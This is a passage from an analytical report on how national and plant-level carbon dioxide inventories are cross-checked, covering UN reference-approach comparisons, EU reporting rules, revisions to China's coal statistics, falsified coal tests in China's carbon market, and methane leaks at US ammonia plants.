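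Feedstock probably explains why the energy figures differed so much more than the carbon dioxide figures. New Zealand makes methanol from natural gas and uses coal to turn iron sand into steel. Apparent consumption includes this gas and coal, but the reference approach subtracts their carbon before calculating emissions. For every 100 units of gas energy in the sectoral approach, the reference approach had 135.8 units of supply, but its carbon dioxide figure corresponded to only 107.4 units. If both approaches used the same carbon content, feedstock would have to account for the other 28.4 units, or 21 percent of the supply, which is plausible for a country with a large methanol industry. The UN table had a separate column for subtracting feedstock energy so that countries could make a fairer comparison.

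The differences in carbon dioxide need another explanation. Some gas may have burned without being counted in any sector. For coal, the reference estimate was lower, possibly because of the steel industry. Under the current method, the reference approach excludes all the carbon in coal used as a reductant, even if a plant later burns the resulting gas for energy, while the sectoral approach can include that gas. New Zealand had discussed how its differences varied from year to year, but the reviewers still recommended further work to reconcile the fuel data.

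Ukraine's differences for 2004 were larger, at 11.0 percent for carbon dioxide and 40.5 percent for fuel consumption. GHG Institute's *Review Report for Ukraine* shows that reviewers found Ukraine had mistakenly left feedstocks and other non-energy fuels in its apparent consumption, which inflated the difference in fuel consumption.

Removing them did not fully close the gap, and the reviewers suspected mistakes in the statistical forms. They also found that some of the inventory's figures, such as the one for jet fuel use, differed significantly from those Ukraine had given the International Energy Agency. They asked Ukraine to check the statistical forms before using them in any calculation. The 40.5 percent figure was therefore poor evidence of missing fuel, but investigating it led the reviewers to data that needed correcting.

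### A smaller gap in the United States

The US figures for 2018 were much closer. *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice* (Chen and Brauch, 2021) takes them from EPA's national inventory. Estimated emissions were 1.6 percent lower under the reference approach than under the sectoral approach. Estimated consumption was also lower under the reference approach for petroleum (3.4 percent) and coal (1.7 percent), but 0.4 percent higher for natural gas.

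The two approaches classify fuel differently, which contributed to these gaps. The reference approach has to assign an energy content to crude oil, although that content varies by grade. The sectoral approach uses figures for the refined products that people burn. For coal, the reference approach uses categories such as anthracite and bituminous, while the sectoral approach uses statistics on the coal that each sector bought.

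EPA considers its sectoral estimate more accurate than the reference approach because American data collection has focused more on individual products than on total energy flows. If so, the 1.6 percent gap may come more from errors in the reference approach than from errors in the reported total. American fuel use emitted about 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2018, so the gap is still about 80 million tonnes, as much as 31 power stations like the one in the earlier examples emit.

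### Errors that leave no gap

The two approaches often share data, so they can agree closely even when both are inaccurate. In the UNFCCC example with the missing enterprises, both approaches used the same national energy balance. When a statistics office revises supply and use together, as China's has done for coal, both estimates change and the gap between them can stay small.

The approaches also share heating values and carbon contents. The UNFCCC recommends this so that differences in assumptions do not obscure differences in the fuel data. But a wrong carbon content then puts the same error in both estimates, so comparing them does not reveal it.

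The GHG Institute's *Review Issues* advises reviewers to concentrate on fuel quantities because carbon contents and heating values vary little. Quick estimated a 1.3 percent error in the emission factors of American coal plants, which partly supports this advice, but the error could be much larger in a country that rarely tests its coal.

The reference and sectoral approaches can both miss the same aviation fuel. A question in the UNFCCC course describes a small country that had no domestic airlines and assumed that all its jet fuel went to international flights. The reference approach would subtract that fuel as international bunkers, and the sectoral approach would leave it out of domestic transport, so the two estimates would agree. When reviewers asked about helicopters and military aircraft, the country found data showing that its police and armed forces used some of the fuel.

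Supply and use can also match because of how statisticians fill gaps in the data. Suppose a country's coal supply is 100 million tonnes, and its power stations and factories report burning 92 million. The statistics office has no survey of households, so it assigns them the remaining 8 million. If a power station leaves 108,000 tonnes out of its report, the office assigns that coal to households as well. Supply and use still match exactly, and the national emissions total is still about right, but some of the power station's emissions appear under home heating.

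The table gives the effect of several errors on the comparison. It assumes that the statisticians make no other adjustment.

| Error | Reference estimate | Sectoral estimate | Does a gap appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of fuel users misses some factories | Correct | Too low | Yes |
| Smugglers bring in petrol that filling stations record as sold | Too low | Correct | Yes |
| Analyst forgets to subtract bitumen | Too high | Correct | Yes |
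| Unrecorded mine sells coal to unrecorded brick kilns | Too low | Too low | No |
| Both approaches assume too little carbon in coal | Too low | Too low | No |
| Domestic jet fuel recorded as international | Too low | Too low | No |
| Factory's fuel recorded under households | Correct | Correct in total | No |

Agreement between the two approaches also doesn't show where the fuel was burned. Inventories assign road fuel to the country where it was sold. In another exercise in the course, a country's own vehicles account for only a quarter of its road fuel sales, and drivers from neighbouring countries buy much of the rest and take it home in their tanks. Both approaches count all of this fuel in the selling country's emissions.

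### Plant reports and national inventories in the EU

EU governments can make a more detailed comparison because they also have verified reports from the plants in the Emissions Trading System. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999* (2018) requires each government to assign these plants' emissions to the categories in its inventory and report their share of each category. Where relevant, the government must also report whether the inventory is consistent with the verified plant reports and with the energy statistics that the country sends to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

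Suppose an inventory gives 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for public electricity and heat, and the plants in that category report 48 million, or 96 percent. The other 2 million could come from boilers too small for the trading system. If the plants reported 52 million instead, the inventory would have a problem, because part of a category cannot emit more than the whole. The inventory may have omitted a plant, or an official may have assigned a factory's emissions to the wrong category.

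The two systems also have different rules, so their figures can differ even when both are correct. The trading system counts carbon dioxide bound in urea as the fertiliser plant's emissions, whereas the inventory counts it where farmers spread the urea. A plant that makes 500,000 tonnes of urea a year would therefore report about 367,000 tonnes more carbon dioxide than the inventory assigns to it.

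Steelworks are also difficult to check because a plant may submit one verified figure for its whole site, while the inventory divides the site's emissions between industrial processes and energy. The UNFCCC handbook tells reviewers to check that no carbon is counted twice or left out, and to ask for a carbon balance. If an inventory agency changes how it divides the emissions from one year to the next, both categories will differ from the plant data even though the total remains correct.

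A close match between a national inventory and verified plant reports may show only that the inventory agency copied and classified the figures correctly, because many agencies use those reports as their source for large plants. *Annual European Union greenhouse gas inventory 1990–2023 and inventory document 2025* (Mandl, Pinterits and colleagues, 2025) found that governments used the more detailed methods for 96.4 percent of EU carbon dioxide emissions from solid fuels in public electricity and heat. Detailed data generally make an inventory more accurate, but any taken from the emissions trading system can't also serve as an independent check on it.

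### The comparison with Eurostat

To check its inventory against energy statistics, a government calculates the reference approach twice, once with the data in its inventory and once with the data it sent to Eurostat. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1208* (2020) requires the government to explain any difference of more than 2 percent between the two figures for total apparent consumption of fossil fuels. The UN's test instead compares the reference approach with the sectoral approach.

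Both calculations use the same method, so any gap between them must come from the data. For instance, one department may have used a revised figure for coal stocks while another used the old one. The check will miss an error that was already in the data when both departments received it. EU law requires governments to make "every reasonable effort" to keep their energy statistics and inventories coherent. This encourages officials to resolve contradictions, but the figures may then agree only because officials coordinated them.

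The checks have a tight schedule. Governments submit their inventories by 15 January, and EU staff send them questions by 28 February. Governments reply by 15 March, and the EU submits its combined inventory to the UN by 15 April. The figures are for the year before last, so these checks could not catch an error in 2025 data until early 2027.

The EU normally also calculates a reference approach for the whole union from Eurostat data. In 2025 it could not do so because of persistent problems with the UN's reporting software. Mandl and colleagues report that staff still compared each country's inventory with its Eurostat data.

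### From a national gap to a single plant

These thresholds are far too wide to detect under-reporting by a single plant. The table compares the under-reporting power station from the earlier examples with the two thresholds, for a country whose fuel use emits 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. For comparison, Poland's net emissions of all greenhouse gases were 316 million tonnes in 2023. The table treats the EU's limit on fuel consumption as an equal percentage of emissions.

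| Quantity | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide | Share of national fuel emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power station's shortfall | 0.26 | 0.09% |
| Power station's entire emissions | 2.56 | 0.85% |
| EU threshold for comparison with Eurostat | 6 | 2% |
| UN threshold for comparing the two approaches | 15 | 5% |

The power station could disappear from one of the records altogether without pushing an otherwise perfect comparison over either threshold.

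A larger gap would not identify the plant either. If 1 million tonnes of coal are missing from the users' returns, one power station may have hidden all of it, or 100 factories may each have omitted 10,000 tonnes. To find out which happened, investigators would need to match each importer's and mine's sales with each buyer's purchases, using the invoices and stock surveys that plant inspectors already rely on. But in a country with only one large coal user, customs records and the change in stocks give a fairly direct estimate of what that plant burned.

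EU governments have a financial reason to investigate, because they have national targets for most emissions outside the trading system. Officials calculate those emissions mainly by subtracting the verified plant reports from the national total. If the power station under-reports by 0.26 million tonnes but the national total comes from accurate fuel statistics, the missing tonnes are counted as emissions under the government's target. The government then has to make up for emissions that the plant's operator should have paid for. But if officials copied the inventory figure from the plant's report, the national total will be too low by the same amount, and the missing tonnes will appear in neither account.

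The EU also reviews national inventories in detail, with the next reports due in August 2027 and August 2032. Reviewers can correct an error in a single source if it exceeds 0.05 percent of the country's total emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is smaller. For a country that emits 300 million tonnes, the threshold is 150,000 tonnes, so the power station's shortfall would be large enough to correct if it had led to an error in the inventory. The reviewers would still have to find the error, and the comparison of national totals would give them no reason to look at that plant.

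## Errors in China's coal statistics and coal tests

Comparing reported emissions with energy statistics is only useful if the statistics are accurate. China burns more than half of the world's coal, and for years its official figures left out more than a tenth of the coal it burned. Some Chinese power stations also submitted false laboratory tests of how much carbon each tonne of their coal contained.

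### Two official totals for the same coal

China's National Bureau of Statistics publishes a national energy balance and one for each province. The provincial figures should add up to the national figure. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Guan, Liu and colleagues calculated carbon dioxide emissions from both sets for 1997 to 2010. For 2010, the national balance gave 7,693 million tonnes and the 30 provincial balances together gave 9,084 million. The gap of 1,391 million tonnes, 18 percent of the national figure, was about as large as Japan's annual emissions.

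Coal caused 71 percent of the gap, oil 12 percent, natural gas 2 percent and other fuels, such as coke oven gas, 14 percent. Guan and colleagues used the same emission factors for both calculations, so the gap came from the provinces recording more fuel. They recorded 3,910 million tonnes of raw coal, against 3,163 million in the national balance. Coal-washing plants and manufacturers each accounted for 37 percent of that difference, heating plants for 14 percent and power stations for only 2 percent.

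The statistics bureau attributed the discrepancy to the national and provincial offices using different factors to convert fuels into a standard unit of energy. That can't fully explain it, because the figures also differed in tonnes, before any conversion.

Guan and colleagues offered two other explanations. Small firms produced 31 percent of China's coal in 2009, and many had no proper records or nobody qualified to fill in an energy survey. The government had also ordered many small mines and washing plants to close, but some reopened or moved. In the provincial balances for 2009, raw coal consumption exceeded supply by 522 million tonnes, and unrecorded mines could explain most of that gap.

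The other explanation was political. Superiors judged local officials by economic growth, so an official who exaggerated output had a reason to report enough energy use to match. The provinces' reported economic output totaled 9 percent more than the national figure. The central government had promised to cut energy use per unit of output by 20 percent between 2006 and 2010, and a low coal figure made that target easier to meet.

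The provincial and national figures for steel, pig iron and cement differed by only 2 to 3 percent. Guan and colleagues took this as a further sign that provinces overstated their energy use. But these figures would also agree closely if the errors in the coal data came mainly from small mines and workshops, because heavy industry had become concentrated in large plants that kept better records. The gap between the provincial and national coal figures could not show by itself whether the provinces had counted too much coal or the national office too little.

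### The coal that the 2013 census added

China periodically holds an economic census meant to cover every business in industry and services. Between censuses, the national statistics bureau relies on reports from large firms and samples of smaller ones. After the census for 2013, the bureau raised its coal figures for every year since 2000.

Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew calculated how this changed estimates of past emissions in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions*. The bureau had raised the energy from coal by 13.6 percent for 2013 and by 12 to 14 percent for every year since 2005. This raised estimated carbon dioxide emissions for 2013 by 925 million tonnes, or 11 percent, and the total for 2000 to 2013 by 7.6 billion tonnes, 98 percent of it from coal. The censuses for 2004 and 2008 had also led to revisions, typically of 5 to 10 percent and almost always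 upwards.

In 2012 the provinces' total coal consumption was 24 percent above the national figure. The revised figure was roughly halfway between the two, so if it is right, the provinces overcounted and the national office undercounted, each by about a tenth.

Before the revision, apparent consumption for 2012, calculated from national supply data, was 7.8 percent, or 274 million tonnes, above the consumption that coal users reported. This gap would have exceeded the UN's 5 percent threshold for comparing the reference and sectoral approaches, and it correctly indicated that users' reports were too low. But it understated the error because the supply figures were also too low. EIA's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015) found that the bureau had raised its figures for coal production by up to 7 percent and for consumption by up to 14 percent.

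After the revision, apparent and reported consumption for 2013 differed by only 0.1 percent, and the provincial gap for that year almost disappeared. Korsbakken and colleagues presumed that the new data were more accurate because these contradictions were gone, but still considered the uncertainty high. The bureau had not explained why the revision was so large. Some of the new agreement also came from assigning coal with no known user to a user. The International Energy Agency's *Special data release with revisions for the People's Republic of China* states that this demand now appeared mainly under industry.

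The environmental group NRDC cited an analysis by the research firm BNEF of which sectors had used the added coal. Sectors such as petrochemicals and textiles accounted for 80 percent of the extra industrial demand, while the figures for power stations fell by 6.3 percent. Inspectors checking every large power station in China would therefore not have found the missing coal.

### How much carbon a tonne of Chinese coal contains

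Even accurate figures for coal tonnage can give a misleading estimate of emissions. Preliminary statistics showed that the tonnage of coal consumed in China fell by 2.9 percent in 2014, and the International Energy Agency used this to estimate that the country's carbon dioxide emissions had fallen by about 1.5 percent. Later data showed that the energy from coal had not fallen, and Korsbakken and colleagues estimated that emissions had risen by 0.8 percent.

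Liu, Guan and colleagues (2015), in *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production*, tried to correct the figures for both the quantity and the quality of China's coal. For quantity, they used apparent consumption, reasoning that state-owned companies mined 97 percent of the coal and kept good records of its weight. This put their estimate of China's energy use for 2000 to 2012 10 percent above the official statistics of the time.

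To assess coal quality, Liu and colleagues used carbon contents from 4,243 mines and from 602 separate samples taken in the 100 largest mining areas. The production-weighted average was 53 percent carbon for the mines and 54 percent for the samples. The coal was poor mainly because it was high in ash, which made up 27 percent of the samples, compared with 14 percent of American coal. Liu and colleagues also estimated that 92 percent of the carbon burned, below the IPCC's default of 98 percent.

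They concluded that Chinese coal emitted 40 percent less carbon per tonne than the IPCC's default, but the difference is 30 or 31 percent by their own figures, which are 0.49 to 0.50 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal against a default of 0.713. Compared the other way, the default is more than 40 percent higher than the measured value.

Their estimate for fuel and cement together in 2013 was 9.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The European database EDGAR's estimate was 14 percent higher, at 10.4 billion. Part of the difference came from their lower estimate for cement.

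### The objections to the lower estimate

Teng and Zhu (2015), in *谁的估计更准确？*, argued that the comparison with the IPCC was unfair. Teng worked at Tsinghua University and Zhu at a research institute under the planning agency that prepared China's official inventory. They pointed out that the IPCC has separate default values for five types of coal rather than a single one. Liu and colleagues had compared an average for all types with 0.713, which is the value for coking coal and the highest of the five.

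| | IPCC, coking coal | IPCC, ordinary bituminous coal | Liu's 602 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating value, GJ per tonne | 28.2 | 25.8 | 20.6 |
| Carbon, kg per GJ | 25.8 | 25.8 | 26.3 |
| Share of carbon oxidised | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Carbon emitted, kg per tonne of coal | 713 | 652 | 499 |

The objection is right, but the samples still emitted almost a quarter less carbon per tonne than ordinary bituminous coal. Teng and Zhu calculated that China's official inventory for 2005 also implied a low figure, 533 kg of carbon per tonne, so their actual disagreement with Liu was about 8 percent.

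Teng and Zhu also found that Liu and colleagues had compared totals that covered different emission sources. China's official total for 2005 included lime, steel and waste incineration, which Liu and colleagues' new estimate left out. When both totals covered the same sources, the new estimate was 7.6 percent below the official one instead of 12 percent.

Another objection was that Liu and colleagues applied the mix of coal mined in 2011 to every year. Anthracite's share of production had fallen from 22.6 percent in 2005 to 13.3 percent in 2011, while lignite's share had doubled to 9 percent. *New dynamics of energy use and CO2 emissions in China* (2018) supports this objection. It reports that the average heating value of Chinese coal fell from 2005 to 2011 and later recovered. A fixed carbon content per tonne would not reflect either change.

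Chinese statistics also mixed up raw coal, which contains rock from the mine, with the cleaner coal that mines sell. Suppose a washing plant takes in 100 tonnes of raw coal that is 50 percent carbon and ships 75 tonnes that is 62 percent carbon. Customers receive 46.5 tonnes of carbon, and the rest is discarded with the waste rock. An analyst who multiplies the raw tonnage by the carbon content of the washed coal gets 62 tonnes, a third too much. Teng and Zhu recommended that China base its statistics on the coal that mines sell, because sellers test it and keep the results.

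### Errors that cancel in the total

The carbon contents per unit of energy in the table differ by only 2 percent. Korsbakken and colleagues therefore applied Liu's value to the revised energy statistics.

Their percentages imply that burning fuel emitted about 9.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2013, compared with 8.5 billion in Liu's estimate. Adding Liu's figure for cement brings the total to about 9.8 billion, which closes roughly half of the gap between Liu's total and EDGAR's. The older estimate was more accurate than Liu and colleagues believed, because it assumed too little coal and too much carbon per tonne, and these errors partly offset each other.

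Errors in coal tonnage and heating value can cancel almost completely. For example, a statistics office might record 100 million tonnes of coal and assume a heating value of 25.8 GJ per tonne, when the country actually burns 114 million tonnes of poorer coal with a heating value of 22.6 GJ per tonne. At 94.6 kg of carbon dioxide per GJ, both calculations give 244 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even a perfect satellite measurement of the country's emissions would match this total and reveal neither error. If someone then corrected the tonnage but not the heating value, the errors would no longer cancel, and the estimate would rise to 278 million tonnes.

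### Why a high default rewarded coal tests

China's national carbon market began trading in July 2021, initially for power stations only. A plant must buy allowances if it emits more per unit of electricity than a set benchmark. Its reported emissions depend partly on the carbon content of its coal, which it was supposed to have tested every month. A plant without a valid test had to use a default of 33.56 kg of carbon per GJ, far above the average of 26.59 kg that Liu and colleagues had measured.

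A high default is a reasonable way to make operators test their coal, but this one made a missing test very expensive. The table applies three carbon contents to the 27.09 million GJ of coal burned by the power station in the earlier examples, assuming all the carbon is oxidised.

| Carbon content used | Kg of carbon per GJ | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Average of Liu's samples | 26.59 | 2.64 |
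| Default until June 2022 | 33.56 | 3.33 |
| Default from June 2022 | 30.85 | 3.06 |

With the old default, the plant would report 0.69 million tonnes more than with a typical test. The plant's free allowances depend on how much electricity and heat it produces, so the test would not reduce them.

S&P Global's *China carbon market still needs to enhance top-level design, roadmap* (2022) traces the falsified tests to this default. The article relies heavily on SinoCarbon, a consultancy that had a reason to blame the rules because the government had accused it of careless verification. The arithmetic still supports the explanation.

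Timing made the problem worse, because the market's first compliance period covered emissions from 2019 and 2020. A plant that had kept no coal from those years had nothing to test in 2021, so it could either accept the default value or fabricate a sample.

### What the ministry found

The Ministry of Ecology and Environment sent 31 teams to check emissions reports between October and December 2021. In March 2022 it named four companies that had helped power stations submit bad data. *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (Hou, 2022) describes the findings.

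Zhongtan Nengtou, a Beijing firm, knew that some plants had kept no samples from 2019 and 2020 and suggested that they supply fake ones. Other plants handed over their samples in batches, and the firm issued a separate report for each month. It altered the dates on which it had received and tested the coal. The Dongmei laboratory in Liaoning also issued monthly reports for plants that had not supplied coal every month.

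A false date matters even if the laboratory analysed the coal honestly. Coal varies from cargo to cargo, so a plant that can spread one batch of tests over a year can choose which coal to have tested. It also avoids the default value that applies to months in which it took no sample.

The verifiers should have noticed these problems. The SinoCarbon employees who signed verification reports had not taken part in the verification, and the firm ignored falsified tests and obvious calculation mistakes. Qingdao Xinuo's staff "walked around" a site and "took some photos", and the firm claimed to have checked coal-quality records that did not exist. The ministry disclosed no punishments at the time.

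### Why the weight of the coal cannot reveal a false carbon content

The example power station could report 10 percent less carbon dioxide without hiding any coal. It could falsify only the carbon content, or it could send the laboratory a sample of poorer coal, which would also lower the reported heating value.

| | Honest report | False carbon content | Sample of poorer coal |
|---|---|---|---|
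| Coal burned, tonnes | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| Heating value, GJ per tonne | 25.8 | 25.8 | 23.2 |
| Carbon, kg per GJ | 26.59 | 23.93 | 26.59 |
| Electricity generated, million MWh | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Implied efficiency | 38% | 38% | 42% |
| Reported carbon dioxide, million tonnes | 2.64 | 2.38 | 2.38 |

The tonnage is the same in all three columns, so an inspector could check every invoice, weigh every train and survey the coal heap without discovering that each false report omits 264,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

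The jump in implied efficiency reveals the sample of poorer coal, but a false carbon content produces no similar sign because the amount of heat is correct. Invoices are little help either, because coal contracts seldom specify carbon content. Buyers and sellers care about heating value, which affects the price, but have no financial reason to check the carbon.

An inspector can compare the reported carbon content with the IPCC's defaults for the five types of coal, which lie between 25.8 and 27.6 kg per GJ, so 23.93 would look odd. The inspector can also estimate the heating value from the coal's composition, because burning a kilogram of carbon releases about 33 megajoules. The false test leaves out about 69 kg of carbon per tonne of coal, which should lower the heating value by 2.3 GJ, or 9 percent. If the laboratory report still gave the original 25.8 GJ per tonne, its figures would be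 inconsistent. A smaller falsification could still pass. Reporting 25.8 kg per GJ instead of 26.59 would lower the plant's reported emissions by 78,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and 25.8 is an ordinary value for bituminous coal.

### New rules from 2022

The ministry soon reduced the incentive to falsify tests and changed the paperwork. On 8 June 2022 it cut the default by 8.1 percent, to 30.85 kg per GJ. For the example plant, a missing test then added 0.42 million tonnes to reported emissions, down from 0.69 million, so the plant still had a substantial incentive to falsify a test.

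The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读* (2022) explains the new reporting rules that took effect that April. Within 40 days of the end of each month, a power station must upload its coal consumption, heating value and carbon content, with scans of the stamped records that support them. An accredited laboratory must test the carbon content and measure heating value, hydrogen, sulphur and moisture on the same sample, so that officials can cross-check the results.

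The 40-day limit makes it harder for plants to invent a year of test results afterwards. Plants must also keep their original records for at least five years. Paper records can show that a date or number was changed, but a second laboratory needs a retained sample of the coal to repeat the test. Even a sealed sample is weak evidence if the plant chose unusual coal for it.

Plants also upload the electricity and heat they supply, how heavily they ran their generating units, and the electricity they buy. Officials can use the output figures to calculate efficiency, as in the table above. The purchase figures provide a weaker check. A power station buys most of its electricity when its units are idle, so large purchases in a month when it reported normal generation would need explaining. If the operator supplies all these figures, officials still need the grid company's readings to check them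 independently.

In China, unlike in Europe, provincial governments choose and pay the verifiers. A plant therefore cannot replace a strict verifier, though a verifier could still do careless work. Verifiers also may not advise the plant, trade allowances or use staff who worked for the plant in the previous three years.

More detailed reporting and auditing guidelines took effect in 2023. According to Xue, they cover how to verify coal consumption, carbon content and heating value.

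Chongqing, in southwestern China, has published results from the monthly checks. The Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报* covers 32 companies in 2024. District officials first checked that each submission was complete and sent submissions back 35 times. The city's technical reviewers then found 286 more problems and sent submissions back 203 times. In total, there were 238 returns for the 384 monthly submissions the companies had to make, although some submissions went back more than once. Two companies each had 14 returns.

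In most cases the supporting documents were incomplete or did not support the reported figure. This suggests that poor records were still common two years after monthly reporting began, and that reviewers were reading the documents. It isn't evidence of fraud, and the bureau does not say how these problems affected reported emissions.

### Stack monitors and the position in late 2026

Measuring carbon dioxide in the smokestack would avoid the coal test. China has run trials of this at power stations, and *Comparison and Optimization Path of Quality Control Systems* (2025), by researchers at the National Institute of Metrology and other Chinese measurement bodies, reviews ways to control the quality of the data. If Chinese monitors and fuel records disagreed as much as those at the American coal plants, the earlier test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would catch the 10 percent understatement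 in the table little more than half the time. It would usually miss the 3 percent understatement.

By August 2026 the market had expanded beyond power stations to steel, cement and aluminium smelting, with petrochemicals and chemicals to follow, according to Xinhua's *China's national carbon emissions market sees trading volume top 930 mln tonnes* (2026). Global Times' *China's cumulative carbon emission trading volume exceeds 1 billion tonnes* (2026) reports that by October the market covered about 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than 65 percent of national emissions. Checking these industries is harder because a steelworks, for example, needs carbon-content figures for many materials besides coal.

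Officials acknowledge that problems remain. In September 2026 the environment ministry and the market regulator began a joint review of how companies in the carbon market measure their emissions. CCTV News' *两部门：对全国碳市场重点排放单位开展碳排放计量审查摸底工作* (2026) reports that some companies still had poor measurement procedures, unsuitable instruments or readings that nobody could trace to a reliable standard. Companies rated A will be exempt from on-site instrument checks, which lets inspectors concentrate on weaker companies. However, good instruments do not prevent someone from giving the laboratory the wrong coal.

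The government has also increased the legal risk for laboratories and consultants. A new environmental code took effect on 15 August 2026. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that it explicitly bans substituting samples and fabricating records, two of the practices the ministry had found in 2021. The environment minister said in September that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem. Gao's *五部门印发通知严惩生态环境技术服务机构弄虚作假* (2026) describes a joint notice on punishing data fraud by environmental service firms, which the ministry, the market regulator, the police, the supreme court and the national prosecutor's office issued that month. The campaign covers environmental monitoring in general, so it will not by itself show how many of the carbon market's coal tests are false. Inspectors could estimate that by taking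 their own samples at randomly chosen plants and comparing the results with the tests those plants submitted.

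## Emissions that fuel purchase records miss

Even if a power station falsifies its coal tests, its invoices still show the coal it bought. Other plants burn fuel they never bought or release carbon from materials that are not fuel, and some buy gas that leaks before it burns. A full carbon balance includes a term for each of these flows. An inspector who only multiplies purchased fuel by an emission factor omits or miscalculates them.

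| Source | Term missing from the calculation | Record that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel made on site, such as refinery gas | Carbon in the crude oil, less carbon in the products | Crude deliveries and product sales, or meters on the site's own gas lines |
| Limestone and other raw materials | Carbon in the raw materials | Quarry weights, production and sales records |
| Leaking natural gas | Gas that left the plant unburned | Methane measurements in the air nearby |
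| Wood and other biomass | Carbon in the biomass | Wood deliveries, or a radiocarbon test of the stack gas |

### Refineries, cement kilns and wood

A refinery heats its crude oil largely by burning the by-products of refining, mainly gas and petroleum coke, a solid that is mostly carbon. Chemical plants also burn their own by-products. Harnisch and colleagues give the example of a plant that breaks naphtha, a light oil, into ethylene and burns the surplus methane and hydrogen elsewhere on the site.

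Suppose a refinery takes in 10 million tonnes of crude containing 8.46 million tonnes of carbon, and burns 6 percent of that carbon. It emits about 1.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide without buying any fuel. An inspector can estimate the carbon burned by subtracting the carbon in the products from the carbon in the crude, but both totals are far larger than the difference. If each total is uncertain by 0.5 percent, the calculated emissions are uncertain by about 11 percent. Meters on the refinery's gas lines would give a better figure, although the operator owns the meters.

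A cement kiln releases carbon dioxide from limestone no matter how it is heated. The kiln makes clinker, lumps that are ground into cement. Clinker is about 65 percent lime, and each tonne of lime made from limestone gives off 0.785 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Making a million tonnes of clinker therefore releases 0.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the limestone. If the kiln uses 3.5 GJ of coal per tonne of clinker, the coal adds 0.33 million tonnes, so a perfect check of the coal would cover 39 percent of the plant's emissions. Cement sales give the inspector a rough outside check on the rest, after allowing for stocks and any slag or ash the plant mixed in.

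Ammonia plants use natural gas both as a fuel and as a source of hydrogen. *Estimation of methane emissions from the U.S. ammonia fertilizer industry* (Zhou, Passow and colleagues, 2019) cites an average energy demand equivalent to 0.73 tonnes of gas per tonne of ammonia, enough to produce about 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas bill covers both uses. Deducting the feedstock as if its carbon stayed in the product would be a mistake, because ammonia contains no carbon. In the US, as in the EU, a plant's reported figure can include carbon dioxide that was used to make urea, according to EPA's *Subpart G Information Sheet*.

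Burning wood can also make records disagree, as it did in the American power-plant data. If wood supplied a tenth of the heat at the example power station, a stack monitor would record about 2.61 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the coal records would account for 2.31 million. The coal-based figure would be 12 percent lower even though both records were correct. A paper mill that burns its own bark has no invoice for it. Trading schemes often count carbon dioxide from wood as zero, so an operator can gain by exaggerating how much wood it burned. A laboratory can test that claim with a sample of stack gas, because fresh wood contains radioactive carbon-14 and coal is so old that its carbon-14 has decayed.

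### Why a 1 percent leak does not show

Suppose an ammonia plant buys 500,000 tonnes of natural gas a year. If all the carbon in the gas becomes carbon dioxide, the plant produces about 1.35 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If 1 percent of the gas, or 5,000 tonnes, leaks out, a calculation from the gas bill treats the leaked gas as burned and assigns it 13,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

About 95 percent of the leaked gas is methane, and Zhou and colleagues count a tonne of methane as equal to 34 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, or 86 tonnes over 20 years. On the century measure, the leak is equivalent to 161,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 12 times the figure calculated from the gas bill. It raises the plant's total by 11 percent, or by 29 percent on the 20-year measure.

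Europe's strictest tier allows an error of 1.5 percent in the quantity of fuel, which at this plant is 7,500 tonnes of gas, more than the leak. To find the leak from fuel records, an inspector would have to compare the supplier's meter with a second set of meters where the plant uses the gas. If the error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 percent, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 1.4 percent. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would then detect the leak about one time in six.

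### Methane from six fertiliser plants

Zhou and colleagues looked for leaked methane in the air instead. They put a fast methane analyser in a Google Street View car and drove it along public roads downwind of American ammonia plants, without telling the operators. The car first circled each plant to check that the methane came from the plant. The plant produced a broad plume, while leaks from small pipes near the road appeared as narrow spikes, which the researchers removed.

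The researchers visited nine plants in 2015 and 2016 and got usable data at six, all in September 2016. At each of these six, the car crossed the plume between 24 and 93 times. They combined the readings with wind measurements to estimate the plant's methane emissions, and revised the estimate after every pass. At the plant they used as an example, the estimate stabilized after about 20 passes.

| Plant | Estimated methane, tonnes a year | Reported methane, tonnes a year | Share of gas lost |
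|---|---|---|---|
| Verdigris, Oklahoma | 2,370 ± 1,310 | 20 | 0.37% |
| Enid, Oklahoma | 1,740 ± 970 | 10 | 0.33% |
| Dodge City, Kansas | 610 ± 360 | 4 | 0.39% |
| Fort Dodge, Iowa | 260 ± 150 | 5 | 0.13% |
| Creston, Iowa | 130 ± 80 | 0.04 | 0.75% |
| Beatrice, Nebraska | 70 ± 50 | 4 | 0.05% |

Together the six plants released about 120 times as much methane as they had reported. Zhou and colleagues applied the average loss of 0.34 percent to all 23 American plants and got 29,000 tonnes a year, give or take 18,000, compared with the 200 tonnes the industry had reported. Their average gives tiny Creston, which had the highest loss rate, the same weight as Verdigris, but weighting the plants by gas use lowers the result only to about 26,000 tonnes.

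The extrapolation is weaker than the measurements. It assumes that six plants represent the industry and that a few days in September represent 340 days of production. Most plants do not publish their gas use, so the researchers also estimated it from production capacity. Their estimates range from 2,000 tonnes under the most favourable assumptions to 139,000 under the least. Even the lowest estimate is ten times what the industry reported.

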